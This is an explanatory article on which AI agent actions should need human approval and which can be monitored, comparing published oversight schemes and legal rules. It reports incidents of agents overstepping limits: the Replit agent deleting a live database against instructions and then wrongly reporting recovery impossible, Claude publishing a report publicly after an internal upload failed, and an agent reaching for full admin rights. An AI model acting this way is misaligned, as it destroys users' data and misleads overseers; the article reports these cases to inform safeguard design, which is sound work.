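# Which automated actions should always need human approval, and which can move to monitoring

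## What is the difference between approving an action and monitoring it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. A chatbot stops once it has answered a question, while an agent, as the AI company Anthropic describes it, plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint paper by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which produces text and images for people to use, and agents, which connect to other software and can act without anyone stepping in. An organisation that deploys an agent must therefore decide, for each action the agent can take, whether a person approves it beforehand or finds out about it afterwards.

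A customer service agent at an imaginary online shop can do seven things: read a customer's record, draft a reply, send the reply, refund $40, change a live system setting (such as the number of days customers have to return goods), delete the customer database, and edit its own permissions. No sensible manager would deliberately give it the last two abilities, but it may get them anyway because software access often comes in bundles. A login that lets the agent correct an address may also let it delete every address the shop holds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats an agent that works through an ordinary computer and browser as able to do anything a person could do with the same machine.

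### One refund under four arrangements

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $40 back. The agent finds the order in the record and decides on a refund. What happens next depends on how the shop has chosen to handle refunds.

Under **approval**, a person must say yes to this specific refund before it takes effect. The agent fills in the amount and the account, then stops, and a request appears on a staff member's screen. If the staff member refuses, the refund isn't paid. It also isn't paid if nobody can be reached, provided the shop follows IMDA's advice to deny actions by default in that case. IMDA also suggests letting the person edit an agent's plan, and requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Approval can prevent any harm that the reviewer notices in time, but the customer has to wait and the reviewer has to give the request attention.

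The software around the agent has to enforce the stop, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask before refunding money. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such safeguards. If the payment system rejects any refund without a staff member's sign-off, the stop works however the agent interprets its instructions.

An **automated check** is software that allows or blocks an action before it runs. It may be a fixed rule, such as one that pays a refund if the order exists, the amount is at most $50 and nobody has refunded it already. It may also be another AI model that reads the request and judges it. Cursor, which makes an agent-based coding tool, uses a model this way, but only a small share of its agents' actions reach the model because lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (sealed-off environments where code can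 do no outside damage) already handle many of them. An automated check can stop the refund as firmly as a person could, and much faster, but a model's judgement may vary from one run to the next. Cursor's engineers tested for this by running the same cases repeatedly. When a case passed six times and failed four, it usually meant that the policy or the prompt left too much open to interpretation.

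Under **monitoring**, the refund goes through at once, and people or software look for problems afterwards. A log records the payment, a program raises an alarm if the refunds in one hour exceed a set number, and a supervisor reads a sample on Friday. These checks don't prevent the $40 from being paid. The supervisor or the program can only stop the next refund, halt the agent or ask for the money back, so the protection depends on how fast they respond and how easily the action can be undone. IMDA notes that agents act so quickly that oversight may struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

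Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together, according to a survey of safety practice for agents by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The survey accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. An undo stack would help the shop reverse a wrong change of setting, but it couldn't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

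Under **prohibition**, the agent may not issue refunds at all, even if a user asks for one. The shop made that decision when it built the agent, ideally by leaving out the refund tool, so nobody has anything to review when the customer writes. An employee can still refund the $40 through another system, but nobody can approve a refund by the agent.

Approval is often called "human in the loop" because the process cannot continue without a person. Monitoring is called "human on the loop" because a person oversees a process that runs by itself. Bengio and colleagues use the phrases this way, but others use them more loosely. IMDA, for example, also applies "human-in-the-loop" to people who review what agents have already done, so "approval" and "monitoring" are less ambiguous terms.

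Real products combine approval and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk operations. On sensitive sites such as email, it enters a "watch mode" that requires the user's active supervision. Watch mode is a close form of monitoring, in which the user can interrupt a task partway through.

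### Why oversight attaches to the type of action

The shop can let the agent read records under monitoring but require a person's approval for a change of setting. Suppose the agent handles 500 conversations a day, each with one record read, one draft and one message sent, and also makes 60 refunds and one change of setting. Approving everything would mean 1,561 requests a day. At thirty seconds each, that is thirteen hours of work, and people who face a stream of near-identical requests tend to stop reading them. Monitoring everything would save those hours, but one bad decision could delete the customer database. To avoid both problems, the shop would group actions with similar possible harm into a consequence class and give every action in a class the same oversight.

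An agent's track record of good behaviour is also specific to a type of action. If it has read ten thousand customer records without incident, that is good evidence that it reads records properly, but hardly any evidence of what it would do with a live setting.

It can be hard to decide which actions count as one type. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking and asks once per session before editing them. When a user approves a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the approval is permanent for that project or command, so later commands of the same pattern run without a person's approval. Tencent uses a scanner to look for suspicious variations. If the user once approved a command that fetches a web page, and the agent later issues one that also writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask again. The shop would face the same difficulty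 with refunds. It might treat "refund $40" and "refund $40 to a bank account that the customer added this morning" as one type, and notice the difference only after the second turns out to be fraud.

IMDA offers a starting list of what should need a person's approval. It first issued the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. The list has four kinds of checkpoint:

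- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as the examples;
- outlier behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Applied literally, this list would require a person at the shop to approve every reply, since it is a communication, every refund, since it is a payment, and the change of setting. That comes to 561 actions a day, or more than four and a half hours of work. IMDA does not seem to intend that. Elsewhere in the framework it describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a predefined amount, and it concedes that continuous human oversight of every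 workflow becomes impractical at scale. The need for approval therefore has to depend on the size of the possible harm as well as on irreversibility, since a sent apology and a deleted database are both irreversible.

Unlike the other checkpoints, the outlier checkpoint depends on circumstances. A $40 refund might normally run under monitoring but need human approval when it is the fifth to the same customer in a week. Software has to detect that it is the fifth, so an automated check comes before the human one. Surprisingly, IMDA's examples do not include an agent editing its own permissions, even though an agent able to do so could remove all the other checkpoints.

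### The user as approver and as observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. It holds the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) constant and changes only the user's part in the work. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can make a very able agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task.

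| Level | Role of the user | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over the agent's work at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and requests changes without taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages, supplies credentials and signs off consequential actions |
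| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

The approver can specify in advance which actions need approval. The agent has to recognise any other consequential actions itself, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn its own revenue as a sign of elevated risk. Feng and colleagues argue that if a user can let a level 4 agent earn revenue with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent, which needs no approval. Approval protects the shop only to the extent that approvers refuse bad actions.

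The observer has less power than a monitoring team would. An observer who noticed odd refunds to one account could only switch the agent off, which would also shut down customer service. Staff with proper monitoring tools could block refunds to that account, try to recover the money and leave the agent answering everyone else. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

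The paper gives no rule for moving a working agent from one level to another. The closest it comes is to propose a certificate. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and a new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it work alone, then gradually add help from a user until it reached some threshold of accuracy. An agent that reached the threshold alone would count as level 5.

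This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, not how much damage it does when it fails. With a 99 per cent threshold, an agent that wrote 99 good replies and deleted the database on the hundredth task could earn the same level as one whose only failure was a reply in the wrong language. The certificate also covers the agent as a whole, but the shop needs separate answers for refunds and settings.

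### Earned autonomy

Current thinking on when to move an action between levels of oversight is that agents should earn their autonomy. The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting of AI safety researchers and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The last of the ten principles in its companion report, on human oversight, lets organisations relax approval requirements if agents demonstrate reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues advise developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax these requirements, instead of setting the level of oversight once. Moving a type of action from approval to monitoring gives the agent more autonomy, and organisations can reverse the move.

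As stated, the principle does not settle which actions are exempt. An approval requirement is a provisional gate if stated evidence could remove it, and a permanent gate if no record of reliable operation would. The six cybersecurity agencies lean towards having some permanent gates. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, human approval should remain in place for high-impact actions even as organisations deploy agents progressively. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July and asked for clear approval points for higher-risk activities. Deleting the customer database is clearly high-impact, but it is much less clear whether the term covers a wrong return period that stays live for ten minutes.

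The principle also doesn't set how much evidence is enough. Two companies in IMDA's case studies expect to loosen a control over time. At Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, staff vet outside messages before its public-facing agent sees them. The company expects to drop this step as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. Dayos, which automates business software, doesn't let its IT agent make security changes, but will reconsider some of these high-risk actions once safeguards have been shown to work in real use. Neither case study gives a number or a test that would trigger the change. IMDA advises that a change in an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review, which gives the shop a procedure but doesn't specify how much evidence it needs.

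Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. They cite Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users automatically approve more actions than other users do, but also interrupt their agents more often.

If a human reviewer would have made the same decision on 1,990 of the 2,000 refunds the shop's agent has proposed, the agreement rate is 99.5 per cent. The manager still has to judge whether ten disagreements are few enough, and whether they were harmless differences of opinion or payments to a fraudster. The shop can't calculate such a rate for deleting the database, because an agent that works properly never proposes it. The shop could run the agent for years without a single case to judge it by.

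## How can automated actions be sorted by consequence?

To sort actions by consequence, the shop's manager considers the harm each one could do if the agent got it wrong, and sets aside for now how often that is likely. The manager can estimate the harm from deleting the customer database, for example, even though the shop has no record of the agent doing so. An action that could do only a little harm can run under monitoring even if the agent sometimes gets it wrong, but one that could ruin the business needs more protection even if the agent has never made that mistake.

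### Six properties of an action

**Severity** is how bad the harm from one wrong action would be. If the agent misspells a customer's name, the customer may be mildly annoyed, but if it tells them that a kettle with a frayed cable is safe to use, someone could get hurt.

**Reversibility** is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual page for a platform that runs agents in factories, counts an action as reversible only if undoing it takes no second operation and leaves no lasting consequence. Few actions would meet this definition, since even changing a setting back is a second operation, yet HiveMQ elsewhere counts configuration updates as reversible. The page's two practical questions are more useful: whether and how quickly someone can restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the platform acts on the result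 first. The shop can correct a wrong return period in seconds, but a customer may already have bought a kettle because of it.

**Reach** is how many people, systems or records one action can affect. In HiveMQ's example, an agent can use the same tool to change an alarm threshold on a single sensor or across an entire site. HiveMQ advises customers to judge an action by the widest effect it can have, and to add a condition that requires approval only when the effect would be wide.

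The **time until someone notices the harm** matters most for actions under monitoring. Staff would notice a deleted database within minutes, because the agent could no longer find any orders. An incorrect return period of 3 days instead of 30 might stay live for weeks before anyone noticed. None of the published schemes compared below treats this time as a separate property, even though they are meant to decide which actions organisations can safely monitor.

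**Sensitivity of the data** is the main reason to worry about read-only actions. Reading a customer's medical history is more intrusive than reading their delivery address, and both are worse if the agent can also send messages.

The last property is whether the action **affects people outside the organisation**. A customer who gets a wrong email can't walk over and ask about it, as a colleague could with a wrong internal note.

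The manager can combine these properties by asking how much harm would remain after someone noticed the mistake and undid what they could. Suppose the shop takes 200 orders a day and the agent mistakenly sets the return period to 3 days. If a supervisor spots the error after ten minutes, one or two orders need correcting. After three weeks, 4,200 do, and some of those customers have thrown away a broken kettle because they thought it was too late to return it. A sent apology, by contrast, leaves almost no harm.

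### Why the agent's confidence and the size of the task are poor substitutes

On HiveMQ's platform, an agent that uses a language model gives its plan a confidence score between 0 and 1. An operator can let actions run without approval only while the score is at least 0.95, or have the agent ask a person only when it falls below 0.85. The score estimates how likely the agent is to be right, but it doesn't measure the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of a draft reply and 99 per cent sure that it should delete the database. A bad draft wastes a minute of someone's time. If losing the database would cost $500,000, a 1 per cent chance of error means an expected loss of $5,000, so the deletion needs human approval even though the agent is more confident about it.

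The number also comes from the model whose judgement is in doubt. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a computer science lecture, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database on the ninth day of a project, even though the user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

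It still makes sense to add an approval step when an agent's confidence is low, but high confidence is a bad reason to remove one, especially where an attacker may have planted text to raise that confidence.

The size of a task is also a poor guide to its consequences. In the Replit case, the agent erased the database with one short command. Drafting replies to 500 customers is a much bigger job, but it affects no one until the agent sends them. The UT Austin lecture sets the boundary by an action's impact, regardless of how hard the action is to carry out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked it.

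### How published schemes draw the lines

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing provider, has published advice on reliability in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* and on security in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) covers agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. It sorts actions by the combination of tool type and environment. The environments are development, where engineers try things out; staging, a rehearsal copy; and production, the live system. HiveMQ gives each tool a fixed risk tier, with examples in *Act on Data*. Anthropic's scale is for grading harm in past sessions.

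| Scheme | Sorts by | Lightest class | Middle | Heaviest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ | Risk tier of the tool, adjusted for context | Low (log readings, publish status updates): no approval | Medium (send alerts, update configurations): asks, then may go ahead if nobody answers. High (write to production databases, create tickets): approval, which a long trusted record can relax | Critical (stop production lines, delete records): approval, never relaxed |
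| AWS, reliability | Impact and reversibility | Low-risk and reversible: no approval | Medium-risk: goes ahead, and an operator knows about it | High-risk or irreversible: approval |
| AWS, security | Type of operation, plus signals such as frequency and time of day | Reading: no approval | Low-risk changes: one reviewer | Payments, deletions, outside messages: stricter approval, possibly by several people |
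| Podala Narasimha | Type of tool and environment | Reading and proposing: automatic everywhere | Changing: automatic in development, notification in staging, approval in production | Deleting: approval in development and staging, refused in production |
| UT Austin | Consequence and reversibility | Observing, and reversible edits to a local copy: automatic | Shared drafts: notification. Emails, grades, deployments: approval of the exact effect | Deleting data, replacing a master key: two people or an emergency procedure |
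| Anthropic | Harm done, from 0 to 10 | 0: overwriting a scratch file | 7: deleting rows from a production database | 10: leaking a company's entire source code |

The sources all let agents read without approval and rank deletion as the most consequential action or close to it, but they disagree about how firmly to block it. HiveMQ would let an agent delete live records if a person approves. Podala Narasimha has the system refuse any direct deletion in production, so the agent can only propose the deletion as a change that a colleague reviews and merges.

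The disagreement over ordinary changes affects far more actions. AWS's reliability advice allows low-risk, reversible changes to go ahead unattended, but its security advice requires one reviewer for any low-risk change. Under the security advice, a person would have to review every corrected address. HiveMQ puts creating a ticket, which seems like one of the most harmless things an agent can do, in the same tier as writing to a production database, possibly because it assigns tiers by tool and can't vary them with what the agent writes in the ticket.

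Some of the middle classes are also less strict than they sound. HiveMQ's "supervised" actions wait for a person, but by default the agent goes ahead if nobody responds within five minutes. At three in the morning, when there may be nobody to respond, a supervised action is therefore closer to monitoring with a short delay. HiveMQ's article on delegating industrial work, however, says that consequential actions shouldn't happen if nobody answers, and HiveMQ's manual recommends that setting for the strictest class. The UT Austin lecture more bluntly tells students never to treat an operator's absence as permission.

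Refusing by default can do harm, though. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the line keeps running. That may be right when the only result is a batch of bad parts. If the fault could injure a worker, a manager would want the agent to stop the line without waiting, so the manager also has to consider the harm from not acting.

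Of the five, only HiveMQ explicitly separates the approvals that could be relaxed after a good record from those that could not. The case for having permanent approval gates is separate from the question of how to sort actions.

Anthropic's scale, by contrast, measures results and doesn't assign a form of oversight. A model graded coding sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separated requested harm from harm the agent caused on its own initiative. Unrequested harm of severity 7 or more appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode, Anthropic's automated check. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and flagged sessions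 aren't typical, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which mode and for what.

For the shop, the anchors are more useful than the percentages because they give staff a common reference, so that "serious" means about as bad as losing live database rows. But a single score combines severity, reach and reversibility. A wrong return period and a leaked home address might both score 5, even though they need different protection. The wrong return period affects every customer but takes seconds to correct, while the leak affects one person and can't be undone.

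Apart from Anthropic's comparison, these schemes come without data on whether they prevent harm. Podala Narasimha says that the paper reports no measured attack-success rates and leaves the experiments to future work.

### What OpenAI's and Google's agents stop to confirm

OpenAI has a guide for developers who let a model operate a browser or a desktop. It divides risky actions by when the user has to be involved:

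- The user must take over for the final step of a password change, and to get past a browser's safety barrier, such as a warning that a site's connection isn't secure.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends or posts anything, confirms a payment, installs software, changes who has access to an account, or takes a medical-care action.
- A clear instruction in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named, or for uploading, moving and renaming files.

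ChatGPT users can partly choose which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps, such as email, that range from "always ask" to "allow all actions". One setting lets ChatGPT take "low-risk" actions without asking. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, which covers three of the six properties. The examples list creating a record together with deleting one, so a user who picks the low-risk setting can't easily tell which actions ChatGPT will take without approval.

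Google leaves more to the user. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent in Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Gemini Spark, a personal agent that keeps working while its user sleeps, should ask before spending money or sending emails, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. It also asks before every task that involves browsing the web, according to the Chrome help page.

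Gemini gives developers seven built-in safety categories: payments, sensitive records, communication, new accounts, general data changes, privacy consent and legal terms. Google lets developers switch some of these off. In its example, a developer disables the category for data changes so that an agent can archive old logs. That category also covers deleting and sharing files, so disabling it exempts much more than archiving. Google warns that confirmation prompts may still appear.

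Google and OpenAI largely agree on when an agent should interrupt the user. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to fill in the whole form and stop just before pressing "Send", so that the user sees exactly what will happen. OpenAI also wants the agent to do the safe work first, but says it must ask before typing sensitive data. A web page can transmit what is typed before anyone presses a button, so asking once the form is complete may be too late.

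These lists suit a person who delegates a few errands and approves each purchase, so the shop can use the categories but can't ask for approval every time.

### The shop's seven actions

| Action | What could go wrong | Starting class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | The agent looks at data it doesn't need | Monitoring, for the customer in the conversation only | A read changes nothing, and the log shows whose record the agent opened |
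| Draft a reply | The draft is useless | Monitoring | Nobody outside the shop sees it |
| Send the reply | Wrong advice, or another customer's details | Provisional gate | The customer can't unread it, but one message reaches one person |
| Refund $40 | The money goes to a fraudster, or goes out twice | Provisional gate | The shop may not get the money back, but each loss is small and the shop can cap the total |
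| Change a live setting | Every customer gets the wrong terms | Provisional gate | The reach is wide, and weeks may pass before anyone notices |
| Delete the customer database | The shop loses all its records | Prohibition | No customer service task requires it |
| Edit its own permissions | The agent gains any power the shop withheld | Prohibition | The agent could remove every other check |

With the three provisional gates, the shop again has 561 approval requests a day, the number that made IMDA's list impractical. It can reduce that number by splitting one type of action in two. Suppose 350 of the 500 daily replies only tell a customer where a parcel is. These can start under monitoring, because software can check each one against the order record before it goes out and a mistake would do little harm. Replies that give safety advice or promise compensation still need approval. That leaves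 211 requests a day, which take about an hour and three-quarters to review at thirty seconds each.

The live setting is different because, at one change a day, the agent would take nearly three years to build up a thousand examples. Approval takes only thirty seconds a day. The shop could in principle remove this gate, but it would gain little by doing so.

Prohibiting the agent from deleting the database is safer than always requiring human approval, though a manager could reasonably choose either. A tired employee could click "yes", and the shop gains nothing by taking that risk. If a customer asks the shop to erase one record, the agent can prepare the request and an employee can carry it out in another system.

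### When the same command can be harmless or disastrous

A table like this only works if software can tell which row an action belongs to, and the name of the tool or command often isn't enough. In Kubernetes, "scale" sets how many copies of an application are running. Scaling from three to five is routine, but scaling to zero switches the application off. Podala Narasimha argues that the harm lies in the number the agent supplies, so the proposed policy checks every argument and forbids scaling to zero, whatever the tool's usual risk.

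The consequences of a code upload depend on its destination. Sending a day's work to the team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public website with the same command is a leak. Anthropic's automated check now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an upload runs. In one internal case, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to finish its task by publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site.

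The shop has the same problem with order histories. Sending one to the address on the customer's account is ordinary service, but sending it to an address that arrived in this morning's message may give it to a thief. A context check compares the recipient with the record and refers the request to a person when they don't match. Similarly, Anthropic's check looks for unsaved changes to code before a command that would discard them, because the command destroys nothing if there are none.

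Many small refunds are a different problem because each one is acceptable by itself. A rule that allows refunds of up to $50 would pass a $40 refund every minute, or $57,600 a day. A fraudster could also split a $200 claim into five $40 claims. The remedy is a cumulative limit on refunds to each customer, to each bank account and in total. The shop normally makes 60 refunds of $40 a day, or $2,400, so the manager might require approval for any refund that would take the day's total above $3,000.

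Podala Narasimha proposes similar budgets for how many actions an agent may take in a period and how much money it may spend. The proposal also includes a circuit breaker, a rule that stops the agent and calls a person if, for example, its repairs to the same object keep failing. The paper argues that runaway loops are the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. An agent might keep restarting a program when the fault lies in a database. Swan, an agent that works in sales software, uses a much simpler version of the idea. It needs the user's confirmation to start more than six delegated tasks at once.

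Scripts are the hardest actions to sort. The command in the Replit incident was "npm run db:push", which contains no word like "delete". An agent may also write a script with a deletion in the middle of a hundred harmless lines. A rule that permits any command beginning with "python" permits anything a Python program can do, so Anthropic's automated check ignores such rules even if the user set them.

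Even a careful reading of the script may not show what it will delete, since a program can decide that while it is running. OpenAI advises enforcing permissions in the tools and environment that the script has to use. For the shop, that means a database that blocks deletions from the agent's login. Kubernetes can apply a similar rule at its central interface. Podala Narasimha recommends checking there as well as at the agent's gateway, because the Kubernetes check still applies if someone steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway.

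AWS and Anthropic differ somewhat on whether rules or a language model should sort actions by risk. AWS doesn't want a model to make the final decision if it has read the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could write text that makes a dangerous request look routine. It prefers fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Anthropic relies on a model for most of these judgements, but there is a category of actions the model should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. Fixed rules handle amounts, recipients and permissions well, but they can't detect dangerous advice about a kettle in a polite paragraph, so the shop would probably need both rules and a model.

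### How engineering can change an action's class

The manager can make an action's consequences less serious by changing how the system carries it out. Deleting a customer's record is severe and final if the system erases the data immediately. If the system only hides the record and erases it 30 days later, a supervisor has time to notice a mistake. The deletion could then move to a lighter class, provided the agent can't shorten the delay or erase hidden records early. Similarly, holding outgoing email for ten minutes gives somebody a chance to stop a reply before it goes out.

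Staging a change reduces its reach. The shop could try a new return period on a copy of the website, then show it to one customer in a hundred for a day. With 200 orders a day, a mistake would affect two of them. A preview helps the approver by showing, before they agree to "update the return settings", that the return period will drop from 30 days to 3 for every new order.

A preview is reliable only if the system then does exactly what the preview showed. The UT Austin lecture recommends tying each approval to the exact content, recipients and timing, letting it expire after 15 minutes, and rechecking the facts when the action runs. For example, if the bank account has changed since a staff member approved a refund, the payment stops and the agent has to ask for approval again.

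Spending caps reduce severity, but by less than they appear to. A cap of $3,000 a day limits the loss to $3,000 only if someone checks the payments every day. If someone checks only a sample every Friday, as much as $21,000 could go out between checks without exceeding the cap. The cap also has to be set in the payment system, where the agent can't raise it.

Backups are the most familiar way to make an action reversible, but they are easy to overrate. Suppose the shop copies its database every night and the agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon. Even if the restore works as designed, the restored copy will not include that day's 60 refunds. The agent may then issue some of them again because it sees no record of them.

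An untested undo shouldn't move an action to a lighter class, because the manager doesn't know how much of the harm it would remove. In the Replit case, the agent declared the data lost, but the restore succeeded. A team that relies on a backup that turns out to be empty makes the opposite mistake, and finds out only when it needs the data. The manager can avoid this by restoring the database to a separate machine, timing the restore and comparing the number of records. The manager can also check whether the agent's login can delete the backups. If the restore takes six hours, a deletion still belongs in the heaviest class, because it means six hours without customer service and the loss of everything since the last backup.

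## Why should some actions always need human approval?

HiveMQ always requires human approval for stopping a production line or deleting records, however long an agent has performed well. A manager who copies that rule should know the reason for it, because the reason determines what evidence could justify relaxing it. If approval is required because a loss can't be repaired, the rule may become unnecessary once someone builds a way to repair it. But if customers have a right to a human decision, the rule still applies even when the software is more accurate than the staff.

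The shop shouldn't remove a permanent gate because of a good record, but it could do so if it redesigned the action, for instance by holding every deletion for 30 days, or if the law changed. The manager can test an argument for a permanent gate by asking whether ten years without a mistake would refute it. If so, the argument doesn't justify making the gate permanent.

### A loss that nobody can reverse

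Monitoring protects the shop only while someone can still correct what the agent did. If the agent destroys the only copy of the customer database, the supervisor can see in the log when it happened but can't recover the database.

Governments reason this way about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them. China had never said so before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House statement, which the German broadcaster DW quotes, affirms "the need to maintain human control" over that decision. This is a political statement, not a treaty, so neither side can inspect the other's launch systems to check compliance.

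In the United States, Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Congress enacted the section, as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records, but under the heading "Sense of Congress", which it normally uses to state a position without creating a duty that a court could enforce. A bill from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) would go beyond the launch decision and class any Defense Department use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence".

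The wider coverage matters because a launch decision is the last step in a long process. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to develop Section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first. It lists automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports, as one of the hazards. A president who has to approve a launch but sees only evidence selected by software may approve one because of a false alarm. An employee at the shop is in a similar position if the agent's request to delete a table comes with the note "duplicate records, safe to remove".

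Ten years without a mistake would not justify letting an automated system launch nuclear weapons without human approval. No country can build up a record of correct launches, and no saving of time or staff could make up for the irrecoverable loss from one wrong launch.

Whether the shop should always require human approval for an action depends on the size of the possible loss. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a thirty-second approval costs 25 cents. Requiring approval for $40 refunds then pays for itself if it prevents at least one complete loss in every 160 requests. In the shop's 2,000 past refunds, the reviewer disagreed with the agent ten times. Even if all ten would have been complete losses, the approvals cost $500 and saved only $400. The shop can drop the approval requirement for refunds after a good record like this, as long as past losses are a fair guide to future ones.

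For a deletion that would cost $500,000, approval pays for itself if it prevents one loss in every two million requests. An agent could be safer than that, but the shop will never see enough deletions to know, so the approval requirement is permanent in practice even if it is formally provisional. The same reasoning applies to other irreversible actions only if the loss would be very large compared with the cost of asking for approval.

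### A decision that someone has to answer for

Suppose the shop begins to sell cookers on credit, and the agent turns a customer down. She may want to explain a late payment from three years ago to someone who can reconsider the decision and be held responsible for it. The shop benefits if 99.9 per cent of the agent's refusals have been correct, but that accuracy doesn't give the customer such a person to talk to.

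European data protection law partly recognises such a claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Declining a $40 refund probably isn't significant enough, but refusing credit may well be. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

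The exceptions weaken this requirement. If the customer consents, the shop may let the agent decide alone, but it must give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A person then reviews the case only afterwards, and only if the customer asks, which is closer to monitoring than to approval. However, the agent's record can't replace the customer's consent.

The rule may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments have been more cautious. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary"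 for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help a shop that wants instant credit decisions. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

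The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override or disregard their output, and stop them. The article also includes measures to keep overseers aware of automation bias. None of this requires a person to approve each action. A company could satisfy much of it with monitoring and a working stop button, if that were proportionate to the risk.

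Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The recital lets the system's operator be one of the two, which makes the second check less independent than it could be. The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

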